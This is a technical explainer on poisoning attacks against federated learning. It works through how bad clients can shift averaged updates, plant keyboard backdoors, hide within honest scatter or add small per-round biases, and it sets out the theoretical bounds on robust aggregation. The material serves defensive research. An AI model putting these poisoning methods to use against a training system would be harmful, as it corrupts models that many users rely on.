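# Federated learning with little data per client: robustness to poisoned and unrepresentative updates

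## Federated training, bad updates and two meanings of sparse data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold separately. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the model's parameters. A central server combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, coined the term and introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind. What people type on a phone is ideal for training a model that predicts typing, but it includes their passwords and private messages. Google later trained features of its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple built a similar system for its keyboard and for Siri. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly,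 Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how groups of hospitals have trained models on their medical records and groups of banks on fraud data.

To protect privacy, the server never inspects the clients' data. It therefore has to accept their updates largely unchecked, and it averages harmful updates in with the rest.

### One round of training

Gboard's next-word model makes a good running example. Type "I love you" and the keyboard offers "and", "too" and "so much". The version that a Google team described in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) was a small recurrent neural network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1.4 million parameters. One round of its training went like this:

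1. The server sent the current model to a sample of phones. A phone qualified only while it was charging, idle and on an unmetered network.
2. Each phone trained its copy on text stored on the device, nudging the parameters so that the word the user had really typed next became more probable. The average phone went through about 400 sentences.
3. Each phone sent back its update, which amounts to 1.4 million numbers, one per parameter, giving the difference between the model after local training and the model before it.
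4. Once 100 to 500 updates had arrived, the server averaged them, moved the model by the average and threw the individual updates away. The next round started from the new model.

In symbols, let $w$ be the current parameters, $\Delta_i$ the update from client $i$, and $n_i$ the number of examples that client $i$ holds. The server computes

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\Delta_i ,$$

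where $m$ is the number of clients in the average and $N$ is their total number of examples. (McMahan and colleagues have the clients return whole models. Since every client starts from the same $w$, averaging models and averaging changes give the same result.) When all clients hold equally many examples, $n$ each, then $N = nm$ and the formula is a plain mean. The server may also add refinements; Gboard's used momentum, which carries part of earlier rounds' movement into the present one.

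The Gboard team ran 3,000 such rounds in four to five days, covering 1.5 million phones and 600 million sentences. On text from users' phones, the model's first suggestion was right 15.8% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the same network trained on a server from logged snippets of text and 12.5% for the older word-counting model. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that federated averaging and its variants were still among the most popular algorithms in practice.

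Gboard has since adopted a different system, described by Daly and colleagues, in which phones upload encrypted training data to a server. Only programs published in advance can decrypt the data, and both decryption and training happen inside secure hardware on the server. Google still calls this federated learning, under a newer definition based on privacy guarantees rather than where the computation happens. Most of what follows concerns the older arrangement, in which the client computes the update.

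### What one update can do to a mean

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single parameter, so the mean is 1.0. If the client that sent 1.0 sends 101 instead, the mean rises to 21, far outside the range of the other four updates.

The client can also choose where the mean lands. The other four updates sum to 4.0, so a client that wants the mean to equal $t$ sends $5t - 4$; for a mean of −10 it sends −54. It doesn't need to know the sum exactly, because the averaging divides any error in its guess by five. To shift a mean of $m$ updates by some amount, one client has to move its own update $m$ times as far. With 500 phones in the round, that takes a large update, but plain federated averaging doesn't limit the size of updates, and the same method works on all 1.4 million parameters at once. The client may also be able to increase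 its weight $n_i/N$ by overstating how many examples it holds, if the server accepts the reported number without checking.

An update of 101 among updates near 1 is easy to spot if someone checks, and even a simple rule such as the median would have moved only to 1.1. A careful attacker therefore stays within the range that honest clients cover, so the width of that range matters a good deal.

### Bad clients and unrepresentative ones

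A bad client is one that sends a corrupted update because of an attack or a fault. McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the practical problems they set aside. Theorists call such a client Byzantine and let it send anything, which covers both faults and attacks. The fraction of bad clients is $\alpha$ and their number is $b = \alpha m$.

An attacker can corrupt an update by feeding false data to unmodified training software, for example by typing the same untrue sentence a thousand times into their own phone, or by tampering with the software and sending whatever numbers they like. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls the first method data poisoning and the second model update poisoning. Model update poisoning is at least as powerful, since an attacker can always work out the update that a poisoned dataset would have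 produced and send that.

It is less clear whether poisoned data can do everything that a directly altered update can. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), a survey of theoretical limits on secure training, reports that for linear and logistic regression with personalised models, any attack through altered gradients has an equally harmful counterpart in poisoned data. The proof requires a convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley), which a neural keyboard model does not have, so the result is suggestive at best for Gboard. The question now has some practical importance because phones in Gboard's new system send data instead of updates, which should leave data poisoning as the remaining route for an attacker who controls only phones.

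Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want to make the model worse for everybody, for example by making a keyboard predict badly. Engineers have a decent chance of catching this because, as Avent and colleagues describe, they normally evaluate a new model on held-out clients or standard datasets, compare it live with the old one and release it in stages. Other attackers want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs containing some trigger. For example, a keyboard might work normally until the user types the name of a certain company, and then suggest "is bankrupt". Average accuracy would hardly change, since few test sentences contain the name.

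Then there are honest clients whose updates simply lie far from the average. McMahan and colleagues took this for granted from the beginning: one person's typing is not a fair sample of everyone's. It has two causes, which later arguments need to keep apart:

- **Sampling noise** is the deviation of a client's update from what unlimited data from the same source would give. Somebody's last 400 sentences may happen to be mostly about a wedding. It fades as the client's dataset grows.
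- **Heterogeneity** is the difference between the sources themselves. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of the words "my name is", which different people will go on completing differently however much they type.

"Honest" here means only that the client followed the procedure on its real data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that honest people also type insults and false rumours. A model can learn these without any attack.

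Suppose the fifth client in the small example sends 3.0. The client could be the person planning a wedding, someone who mixes Spanish and English, or an attacker who picked 3.0 to look like one of them. The server can't tell which, because it has no data to check the number against. El-Mhamdi and colleagues base a proof on this ambiguity. They take one collection of updates and consider two cases that differ in which updates are honest. Any aggregation rule (the formula the server uses to combine many updates into one change) gives the same output in both cases, but the right answers differ, so the rule is wrong in at least one of them.

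In practice the server may have even less information. Gboard's older system used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets a server compute the combined update without seeing the individual ones. This keeps each user's update private from the server, but it also hides an individual update of 101, because the server sees only a rather high sum.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

People who say that federated data are sparse may mean either of two things.

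"Sparse data" may mean that each client holds few examples. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure "few" against the number of trained parameters, $d$, and by that standard a phone's dataset is tiny. A phone proposed changes to 1.4 million parameters from 400 cached sentences, which come to about 1,600 words if they were about as short as the sentences in Google's logs, which averaged 4.1 words.

Sparse data can also mean sparse coverage, where few clients hold any example of a given word, topic or language. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses this sense, though it studies voting rather than model training. Each voter scores only a handful of a vast number of alternatives, such as all the videos on a platform. Some alternatives will get no honest score, so a single malicious voter decides their outcome. Taking the median doesn't help, because the median of one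 dishonest score is that score.

The same thing can happen to a keyboard model. Suppose that one phone in a thousand holds any text about a certain local football club. A round of 500 phones then includes an average of 0.5 phones with such text, and about six rounds in ten include none. In those rounds, no honest text about the club counters a bad client's sentences about it. The bad client's update still changes the same parameters as updates from everyone else's text, so the parallel with voting is loose, and experiments would have to show how far it holds.

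Neither condition implies the other. A hospital may hold a million records and still be the only one in its consortium that treats a particular rare disease, so coverage of that disease is sparse even though the hospital's dataset is large. A million phones with twenty messages each are all short of data, yet the phrase "see you" will appear on nearly all of them. The remedies also differ, because more examples from the same client reduce its sampling noise but don't help with a topic that the client never writes about.

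Engineers also call an update sparse when a client compresses it to save bandwidth, either by sending only some of its 1.4 million numbers or by setting most of them to zero. This third use of the word is unrelated to the other two. A client can send a sparse or a full update whether it has ten sentences or a million.

### Phones, institutions and volunteers

How much this matters depends on who the clients are. When they are phones, there are many clients and each holds little data. Avent and colleagues say the population is typically a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in any one round and 5% or more of those dropping out before finishing. McMahan and colleagues expected far more clients than examples per client, as in their largest test, which used 10 million social-media posts by more than 500,000 authors, or about twenty posts each. The server cannot address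 individual phones by an identifier, and each phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, so nobody can keep a record of which ones behave oddly.

Institutions are close to the opposite case. Avent and colleagues put the usual number at 2 to 100, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. A hospital or bank normally has much more data than a phone, so its updates carry less sampling noise. It has a name and a contract, and it can take part in every round, which gives the others time to notice a problem. Heterogeneity remains, though, and so does sparse coverage. The arithmetic of minorities is also harsher: one bad client among ten institutions makes $\alpha$ = 10%, while one among 500 phones makes it 0.2%. (An attacker may of course control more than one phone.)

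In a third kind of project, volunteers lend computing power to train a model on a common corpus. They contribute processors but no private data. In this respect the project resembles ordinary training in a datacentre, where, as Avent and colleagues note, any machine can read any part of the dataset and the organiser can shuffle and balance it at will. Honest volunteers therefore need not differ in their data sources, and the organiser can reduce sampling noise by handing out larger batches. A volunteer can still return a wrong result, but the organiser has the batch and can redo the calculation.

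### The claim

El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that "sparsity increases model vulnerability". They argue that when client datasets are small, each update will probably land far from where more data would have put it, so honest clients' updates differ even when there is no real difference between the clients. But the work they cite for the claim is *Robust Sparse Voting*, where the vulnerability comes from sparse coverage. These are different mechanisms, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Is the claim true of federated learning in either sense? If so, how does a shortage of data give a bad minority more power, and which defences still work when honest clients have so little data?

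## How small client datasets widen the room for a bad update

This section covers small client datasets and leaves sparse coverage for later. El-Mhamdi and colleagues support their claim with a few lines of algebra about gradients. A gradient is a list of $d$ numbers, one per parameter, giving the direction in which the model's loss on some examples rises fastest. A client trains by moving its parameters in the opposite direction. The algebra gives the typical distance between an honest update and the right answer. Whether that distance helps an attacker depends on what the server does with the updates and how many clients the attacker can corrupt.

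### How far honest updates scatter

Suppose every client draws its examples from the same source, so there is no heterogeneity. Let $\mu$ be the gradient that unlimited data from this source would give. A single example gives $\mu$ plus noise, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume is normal with covariance $\sigma^2 I$. Each of the gradient's $d$ entries then varies independently around its true value with standard deviation $\sigma$.

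A client averages the gradients of its $n$ examples, which cuts the variance of each number to $\sigma^2/n$. The squared distance between the client's average $\bar g$ and $\mu$ is a sum of $d$ squared errors, each about $\sigma^2/n$, so

$$\|\bar g - \mu\| \approx \sqrt{d \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

For a model with a billion parameters and clients with 1,000 examples each, this distance is about 1,000σ. For the early Gboard model, with 1.4 million parameters and some 400 sentences per phone, it is about 59σ if each sentence counts as one example. Updates from two honest phones would be about 84σ apart, since their errors are independent. A phone would need as many sentences as the model has parameters to bring its distance from $\mu$ down to σ.

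Under these assumptions, nearly all honest updates would lie between 59.1σ and 59.3σ from $\mu$, and none would be close to it. So the server can't recognise an honest update by its closeness to the right answer.

The formula is a simplification. Real gradients vary more in some directions than in others, so if σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction, $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ is an upper bound on the typical distance. A phone running federated averaging also takes several training steps, so its update is not a single gradient. Finally, σ is only a unit of measurement, and whether 59σ is large depends on the length of $\mu$, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not report.

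### When scatter helps an attacker

Scatter alone does little harm, because independent errors mostly cancel. The mean of the gradients from 500 honest phones would be about $\sigma\sqrt{d/(nm)}$, or 2.6σ, from $\mu$.

Scatter among honest clients' updates helps an attacker when the server limits or discards outlying updates. The server has to tolerate updates as far out as the honest ones, so a bad client can send one equally far out. Under plain averaging, an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed doesn't need this scatter, since one large enough update can put the mean anywhere.

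How much the attacker gains then depends on what the server measures. Suppose the attacker controls 5 of the 500 phones and the server accepts any update within 59σ of the centre. The attacker can shift all 5 updates by 59σ in one chosen direction, which moves the mean by 1% of that distance, or 0.59σ. The honest phones' errors are spread over 1.4 million directions, and their mean is off by only $\sigma/\sqrt{nm}$, or 0.0022σ, in the chosen direction. The attack therefore moves the mean about 265 times as far in that direction as the honest phones' noise does.

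Along any single direction, updates from honest phones spread by only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.05σ. If the server could compare the updates along every direction separately, and the five bad phones stayed within that spread, they would move the mean by 0.0005σ, less than a quarter of the noise.

These two results differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$, nearly 1,200 here. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ describes the room that a crude check leaves, and a finer check leaves much less. Both shifts grow as datasets shrink, and each would be ten times as large with 4 sentences per phone instead of 400.

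Assuming a normal distribution makes the server's task look easier than it is, because no honest client then lies much farther out than the others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite measurements in which the lengths of language gradients follow a power law, so very long gradients turn up far more often than under a normal distribution. They say this is because most ways of completing a sentence are rare, especially when the completion runs to several words. A phone might hold 399 ordinary sentences and one line copied from a contract in Latin, and that line could dominate the phone's average gradient.

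A large dataset would dilute an unusual line of data, but the same line can dominate a small one. Most small datasets contain no such line, so most honest updates are fairly close together and a few are very far out. If the server accepts these distant updates, attackers can send updates that are just as far out, but if it rejects them, it loses honest clients. If the tail is so heavy that the variance $\sigma^2$ is infinite, averages converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not quantify this effect.

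Some researchers consider sampling noise fixable. They report several proofs that training can withstand any minority of bad clients when all clients draw their data from the same source and each has enough of it.

### The error that no method can avoid

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how well the best possible method could do. In their setting, $m$ machines hold $n$ examples each, all drawn independently from one source. A fraction $\alpha$ of the machines may send anything. These machines may know all the data and the training algorithm, and may act together. The error is the distance between the parameters that training arrives at and those that would minimise the loss on unlimited data. For strongly convex losses (a single valley that curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount), no method can guarantee an error below the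 order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

On the right-hand side, the factor $1/\sqrt n$ is the noise in one client's update, $\alpha$ is the bias that bad clients can add, and $1/\sqrt m$ is what remains of the honest noise after averaging over $m$ clients. Multiplying out gives an attack term, $\alpha/\sqrt n$, and a sampling term, $1/\sqrt{nm}$. Since $nm = N$, the sampling term is $1/\sqrt N$, the error that remains even when every client is honest. The attack term doesn't contain $m$, so recruiting more clients doesn't reduce it if the same share of the new ones is bad. The 0.0005σ in the phone example has the same form, with $\alpha/\sqrt n = 0.01/20$.

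Yin and colleagues prove the bound for one of the simplest learning problems, estimating the mean of a normal distribution. In their analysis, the trimmed mean has an error of the same order as the bound, while the median has an extra error of order $1/n$. For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

That extra term comes from skewed data. The median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and averaging over $n$ examples reduces the skew in a client's update without removing it. Adding clients doesn't help, because the server then estimates the wrong value more precisely. With a million examples in total and ten per client, the extra term would be 0.1 and the sampling term 0.001, if all constants are set to one. So a server that adopts the median to resist attacks may lose more accuracy to small client datasets than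 to the attackers. Yin and colleagues call the median optimal only when $n$ is at least of the order of the number of clients, $m$, and networks of phones usually have more clients than examples per client.

They also ran an experiment that shows why moderate bad updates matter. They divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 40 machines and had two train on false labels, with 0 swapped for 9, 1 for 8 and so on. The updates from these two machines weren't extreme, but under plain averaging they still cut a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%. Each machine held 1,500 images throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when $n$ shrinks.

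### What the bound assumes

Applying the bound to a keyboard takes some care. Most obviously, Yin and colleagues assume that all data come from one common source, which rules out lasting differences between clients. They also assume that each machine keeps the same data and takes part in every round, whereas a phone will probably take part once. A neural network's loss is also not strongly convex. For non-convex losses they prove upper bounds of the same form, but these concern how close training gets to a point where the gradient is zero, and such a point need not be a good model.

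The number of parameters is a bigger problem. The short formula leaves $d$ out. With $d$ restored, the lower bound becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}} ,$$

so an ideal method would pay for extra parameters only in the sampling term. The guarantees for actual methods are much weaker. In Yin and colleagues' theorem for the trimmed mean, a factor $d$ multiplies both terms. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, find the same factor for a related method designed to need fewer rounds. For a model with 1.4 million parameters, a guarantee multiplied by $d$ promises next to nothing.

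The theorem for the median only applies if

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(\cdots)}{m(1-\alpha)}} + 0.47\,\frac{S}{\sqrt n} < \frac12 ,$$

where $S$ bounds the skewness of the gradients and the logarithm is of a large number. The middle term alone requires more than $4d$ clients, which is over 5.6 million for the Gboard model, and a round had at most 500. The last term requires large client datasets. In Yin and colleagues' own linear-regression example, they bound the skewness by 480. If it really were that high, each client would need more than 200,000 examples before the theorem covered it. The true skewness may be far smaller than the bound, so this doesn't show that the median fails for phones, only that the proof is silent about them.

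*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces the growth of the attack error with the number of parameters $d$ to the aggregation rules. It assumes only that the variance of the gradient in any direction is at most $\sigma^2$, which allows heavier tails than Yin and colleagues do. Their trimmed-mean theorem needs tails that fall off at least exponentially, which excludes power laws, and their median theorem needs bounded skewness. Under the weaker assumption, rules that handle each parameter separately can have an attack error as large as $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha d/n}$, while more elaborate rules reduce it to the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. For $\alpha$ = 1%, 400 examples and 1.4 million parameters, these expressions equal 5.9σ and 0.005σ. They differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$, as the two checks did in the phone example.

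Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than $\sqrt{\alpha/n} + \sqrt{d/(nm)}$ under their assumption. Heavier tails thus change the $\alpha$ in the attack term to $\sqrt\alpha$, which makes that term ten times as large when 1% of clients are bad. This bound is probably the more relevant one for language data, though even finite variance is an assumption there.

Researchers still use Yin and colleagues' rate as the yardstick. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) matches it for linear models in which only $s$ of the $d$ parameters are nonzero. The paper's attack term for the median is $\alpha\sqrt{s/n}$, so the zero parameters add almost nothing to it. But in its trimmed-mean method, the initial error is multiplied by about $s\log d/\sqrt n$ each round, so it shrinks only when $n$ exceeds $(s\log d)^2$. With 10 nonzero parameters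 out of a million, that means roughly 19,000 examples on each machine, ignoring constants, so the method may not work for a client with 400 sentences despite its excellent rate.

### Learning from untrusted batches

A separate line of theory studies the data directly rather than gradients. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) opens with a company that wants to learn how often each word follows a given phrase, using what millions of people type on their phones. Each person provides too little text to estimate these frequencies alone, and a few people may be trying to embarrass the company. The paper mentions the "Google bombing" campaigns that made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure".

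Formally, each honest client contributes a batch of $n$ samples from one distribution, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the batches can contain anything. Qiao and Valiant show that the best achievable error is of order $\alpha/\sqrt n$, even with infinitely many clients. This is the same as Yin and colleagues' attack term, and their sampling term disappears because data are unlimited.

Suppose a company wants to know how often "you" follows "I love", each client reports one example of the next word, and 1% of clients are bad. If the true rate is 50.5%, nearly all the bad clients can report some other word, which brings the reported rate down to 50%. If the true rate is 49.5%, nearly all of them can report "you", which brings it up to 50%. The company sees the same data in both cases, so it can't tell the two rates apart however many clients it asks.

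If each client reports 100 instances, an honest client's count of "you" will be near 50, give or take 5. A client that reports 100 out of 100 looks odd, and so does a cluster of clients that report 0. The bad clients have to choose counts that chance could have produced, which limits how far they can tilt the total. Qiao and Valiant prove that bad clients can always make two true rates $\alpha/\sqrt{2n}$ apart look identical. For $\alpha$ = 1% and 100 instances each, the gap is 0.07 percentage points. It was a full point in the example with one instance each, where no report can look odd because an honest person might have typed any single word.

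*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) compares samples grouped by client with pooled samples. If an attacker controls a fraction $\alpha$ of individual samples and nobody knows which samples came together, an error of at least $\alpha$ is unavoidable. Grouping the samples by client lets the server get below that. By the same reasoning, a server that uses secure aggregation, and so sees only a total, loses the $1/\sqrt n$ factor and is left with an error of order $\alpha$ even if each client holds a lot of data.

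Jain and Orlitsky also face the scatter problem from the beginning of this section. With a vocabulary of 10,000 equally common words and 1,600 words per client, every honest batch is at least 1.68 from the true distribution, where the maximum distance is 2. Real words are not equally common, so real batches would be closer. Even a server that knew the true distribution couldn't judge a batch by this distance. But for any fixed set of words, the set's total frequency is the same in most honest batches to within about $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of words per client. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm therefore looks for sets of words whose total frequency in some batches is far from the median, and removes such batches.

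Qiao and Valiant's main method takes time exponential in the size of the vocabulary and works only for $\alpha$ below 1/900. Jain and Orlitsky's runs in polynomial time, works for $\alpha$ up to 0.4, and comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ of the best possible error. In simulations it did nearly as well as a method that knew which batches were bad. Its proven guarantee is looser because it contains a constant of 100, so for $\alpha$ = 1% it improves on the pooled error of $\alpha$ only once each client holds about 46,000 samples. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019), from the same month, gives another guarantee, which gets closer to $\alpha/\sqrt n$ as the number of clients and the computing time increase. Its follow-up, *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), also assumes that the typical honest user's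 batch is too small to learn from alone.

Batch size matters even more when most clients are bad. The server can then no longer identify a single right answer, because the bad clients can imitate a whole honest population. It can only produce a short list of candidates, one of which is close to the truth. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (2022) gives a method for doing this in linear regression. According to *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025), that method needs batches of roughly one over the honest fraction, or about 100 examples per client if 1% of clients are honest. With one example per client, all known methods take time exponential in one over the honest fraction.

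Diakonikolas and colleagues reduce the number of examples needed per client to any small power of one over the honest fraction. If 1% of clients are honest, using the square root would lower the requirement from about 100 examples to about 10, before constants. Their method works with smaller client datasets but needs many more clients, more computation and stronger assumptions about the data. They also give evidence that an efficient method of this kind can't work when client datasets are much smaller than the logarithm of one over the honest fraction.

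### What happens when client datasets shrink

All of these bounds have $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, which seems to support El-Mhamdi and colleagues but doesn't quite settle the matter, because $n$ rarely changes alone. If each client holds less data, either there are more clients or there is less data in total. If there are more clients, the number of bad ones may or may not have grown with them.

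None of these papers works through the alternatives, but putting numbers into Yin and colleagues' formula gives a rough comparison. The arithmetic sets all constants to one and leaves out $d$, so only comparisons between the figures are meaningful. In the first case, 100 clients hold 10,000 examples each, a million in total, and one client is bad. The second case cuts each client's dataset to 10 examples.

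| | Clients | Bad clients | Attack term $\alpha/\sqrt n$ | Sampling term $1/\sqrt{nm}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 10,000 examples each | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 10 each, same total, same share bad | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.0032 | 0.001 |
| 10 each, same total, one bad client | 100,000 | 1 | 0.000003 | 0.001 |
| 10 each, same clients, less data | 100 | 1 | 0.0032 | 0.032 |

Smaller client datasets leave more room for a bad update if the total number of examples and the share of bad clients stay fixed. The attack term grows about 32-fold while the sampling term stays the same, so an attack that used to add less error than sampling becomes the main source of error. The two terms are equal at 100 examples per client.

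If the total amount of data stays fixed and only one client is bad, smaller client datasets reduce rather than increase the harm that client can do. Its update can lie farther from the truth without looking odd, but the client is now one in 100,000 and counts for much less in the average, so the attack term falls about 32-fold.

If the number of clients stays fixed and each has less data, the error an attacker can cause and the honest error grow by the same factor. Their ratio is $\alpha\sqrt m$, which doesn't depend on $n$, so it stays at 0.1 here. The attacker can do more damage in absolute terms, but the finished model is worse mostly because there is less data.

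Restoring $d$ would multiply the sampling term by $\sqrt d$ and leave the attack term unchanged, at least for an ideal method. For a large model, the attack term would then look negligible in every row. That comparison is fair if the attacker only wants to make the model worse overall. But an attacker who wants one particular change, such as a false suggestion after a company's name, cares about one direction in parameter space. The noise along a single direction has no $\sqrt d$ factor, so the table is a better guide to that attack.

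Whether small client datasets increase vulnerability depends on what one holds fixed, and that choice depends on how the attacker gets hold of clients. When fake accounts are easy to create, it makes sense to hold the share of bad clients fixed, since a service with a thousand times as many users can expect roughly a thousand times as many fakes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. The second row of the table fits this situation, and there small datasets do increase vulnerability. If the attacker has to break into real devices one at a time, the number of bad clients is limited and the third row fits better. In that case, a few compromised phones among 100,000 are less dangerous than one compromised hospital among 100.

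Between these extremes is a break-even point. With the total $N$ fixed and $b$ bad clients, the attack term equals $b/\sqrt{mN}$, so it grows only if $b$ grows faster than the square root of the total number of clients, $m$. If the total rises from 100 clients to 100,000, an attacker who had one client needs about 32 to do the same damage. Getting that many is easy if accounts are free, but much harder if each one requires a stolen phone.

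Heavy tails remove this margin. Zhu and colleagues' attack term is $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$, which equals $\sqrt{b/N}$, so when the total amount of data $N$ is fixed, it depends only on the number of bad clients $b$. In the worst case, one bad client among 100,000 could do as much damage as one among 100. Under that bound, dividing the same data among more people gives no protection against a given number of compromised devices or fake accounts.

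## Honest clients who differ from the majority

The bounds in the previous section mostly assume that honest clients draw their data from one source. Real clients draw from different sources, and larger datasets don't remove this heterogeneity. El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard it as the bottleneck for secure training.

### What one round can't reveal

Let $\mu_i$ be the gradient that unlimited data from client $i$'s own source would give, and $\bar\mu$ the average of these over all honest clients. The client's actual gradient $g_i$ differs from $\bar\mu$ for two reasons:

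$$g_i - \bar\mu = \underbrace{(g_i - \mu_i)}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{(\mu_i - \bar\mu)}_{\text{heterogeneity}} .$$

The first part has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, as before, and the second doesn't depend on $n$. If the second part's average squared length is $\zeta^2$, then an honest gradient's squared distance from $\bar\mu$ averages $d\sigma^2/n + \zeta^2$.

When $n$ is small, the first term, sampling noise, can hide the second, the client's real difference from the majority. Sampling noise puts an early Gboard phone with 400 sentences about 59σ from the average. If its owner writes in a dialect that moves the phone's $\mu_i$ by another 10σ, the distance rises only to 60σ, because independent errors add as squares. A phone with 389 sentences whose owner doesn't write in a dialect would be just as far from the average.

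If a second update from the same phone, trained on new text, differed from the average in the same direction as the first, the cause would probably be the source rather than chance. But a phone usually takes part only once. The server could ask it to split its text in half and send an update from each half, though a temporary topic, such as a wedding the user is planning, would appear in both, and a malicious client could send two updates that agree.

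### Two readings of the same updates

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that heterogeneity leaves an error that no aggregation rule can remove. A small case shows the whole argument. There are 100 clients, the server knows that 10 are bad, and each update is a single number between −1 and +1. The server receives −1 from 90 clients and +1 from the other 10. There are at least two possible explanations:

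- The 10 clients that sent +1 are bad. The honest mean is −1.
- The 10 clients that sent +1 are an honest minority, and 10 of those that sent −1 are bad. The honest clients are then 80 at −1 and 10 at +1, so their mean is $(-80+10)/90 = -0.778$.

The server receives the same 100 numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same output in both. The two honest means are 0.222 apart, so that output must be at least 0.111 from one of them. Only the midpoint, −0.889, keeps the error to 0.111 in both cases.

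For $m$ clients, $b$ of them bad, and updates of length at most $R$, the same argument gives an unavoidable error of

$$\frac{b}{m-b}\,R .$$

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state the result for the squared error, with a factor of ½ as slack. The result holds in any number of dimensions because the clients' differences can all lie along one line.

In the second case the bad clients send exactly what most honest clients send, so no check for outliers could catch them. They do harm by reducing the minority's influence on the result. The problem remains when the minority is larger. With 70 clients at −1 and 30 at +1, at least 20 of the 30 must be honest, but the honest mean could still be −0.556 or −0.333, again a difference of 0.222.

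The proof does not depend on $n$. If all honest clients drew their data from the same source, larger datasets would make their updates more similar, and a 90-to-10 split between opposite extremes would be very unlikely. But if the minority's source differs, even a million more examples per client would not change the split.

### How bad is a squared error of a million?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply the theorem to a model with $10^{12}$ parameters. They write that if one user in 1,000 is malicious, the squared distance between the estimated and true honest means can't be made smaller than $10^6$.

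The squared error of a million comes from taking $R$ to be about $\sqrt d$, which is $10^6$ here. The unavoidable error is then about $10^6/999$, or roughly 1,000, which is 0.1% of $R$. A model with a single parameter would have the same relative error, because $d$ enters only through the assumed size of $R$. So the figure doesn't show that large models are easier to poison relative to how much their honest users disagree.

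The theorem's proof relies on honest clients who differ by up to $2R$, or two million, along the direction of the attack. When honest clients differ this much, an attacker who puts the whole displacement of 1,000 into that one harmful direction moves the result by 0.1% of $R$. The same shift would be enormous if honest updates scattered evenly over all $10^{12}$ directions, because their spread along any one would be about 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the attacker a shift of 1,000 in that case.

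A small share of bad users can change a model's output when honest users are almost evenly split. In one example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a keyboard suggests who the greatest tennis player of all time is, and some users would name Roger Federer and others Rafael Nadal. If honest users choose Federer 40.02% of the time and Nadal 39.98%, one bad user in 1,000 can reverse the keyboard's first suggestion, but not if the split is 45% to 35%.

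Small shifts can also add up. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes attacks that add a slight bias in the same direction every round. Suppose each round has 1,000 clients, one of them bad, and honest updates have a spread of $s$ along the attacked direction. If the bad client shifts its update by $s$, it moves the mean by about $0.001s$ per round. The honest clients' scatter moves the mean by about $0.03s$ per round, but in a random direction each time, so its total effect after $T$ rounds is larger only by a factor of $\sqrt T$. The two effects are equal after 1,000 rounds. After 3,000, the length of Gboard's early training run, the attack has moved the model by $3s$ and the scatter by $1.7s$. This arithmetic ignores how honest updates pull the model back towards the right answer, an effect that should be strong for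 common phrases and weak for those that hardly any clients type.

### Bounds for a whole training run

Karimireddy and colleagues extend the ambiguity argument from one average to training as a whole. They assume that sampling noise has a bounded variance, and that the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$ stays below a fixed limit at every setting of the parameters. Under these conditions, for any training method there are client losses on which the squared length of the honest average gradient stays at or above the order of

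$$\alpha\,\zeta^2 .$$

At the honest optimum this gradient would be zero. The bound holds even for smooth, strongly convex losses, and further training doesn't lower it.

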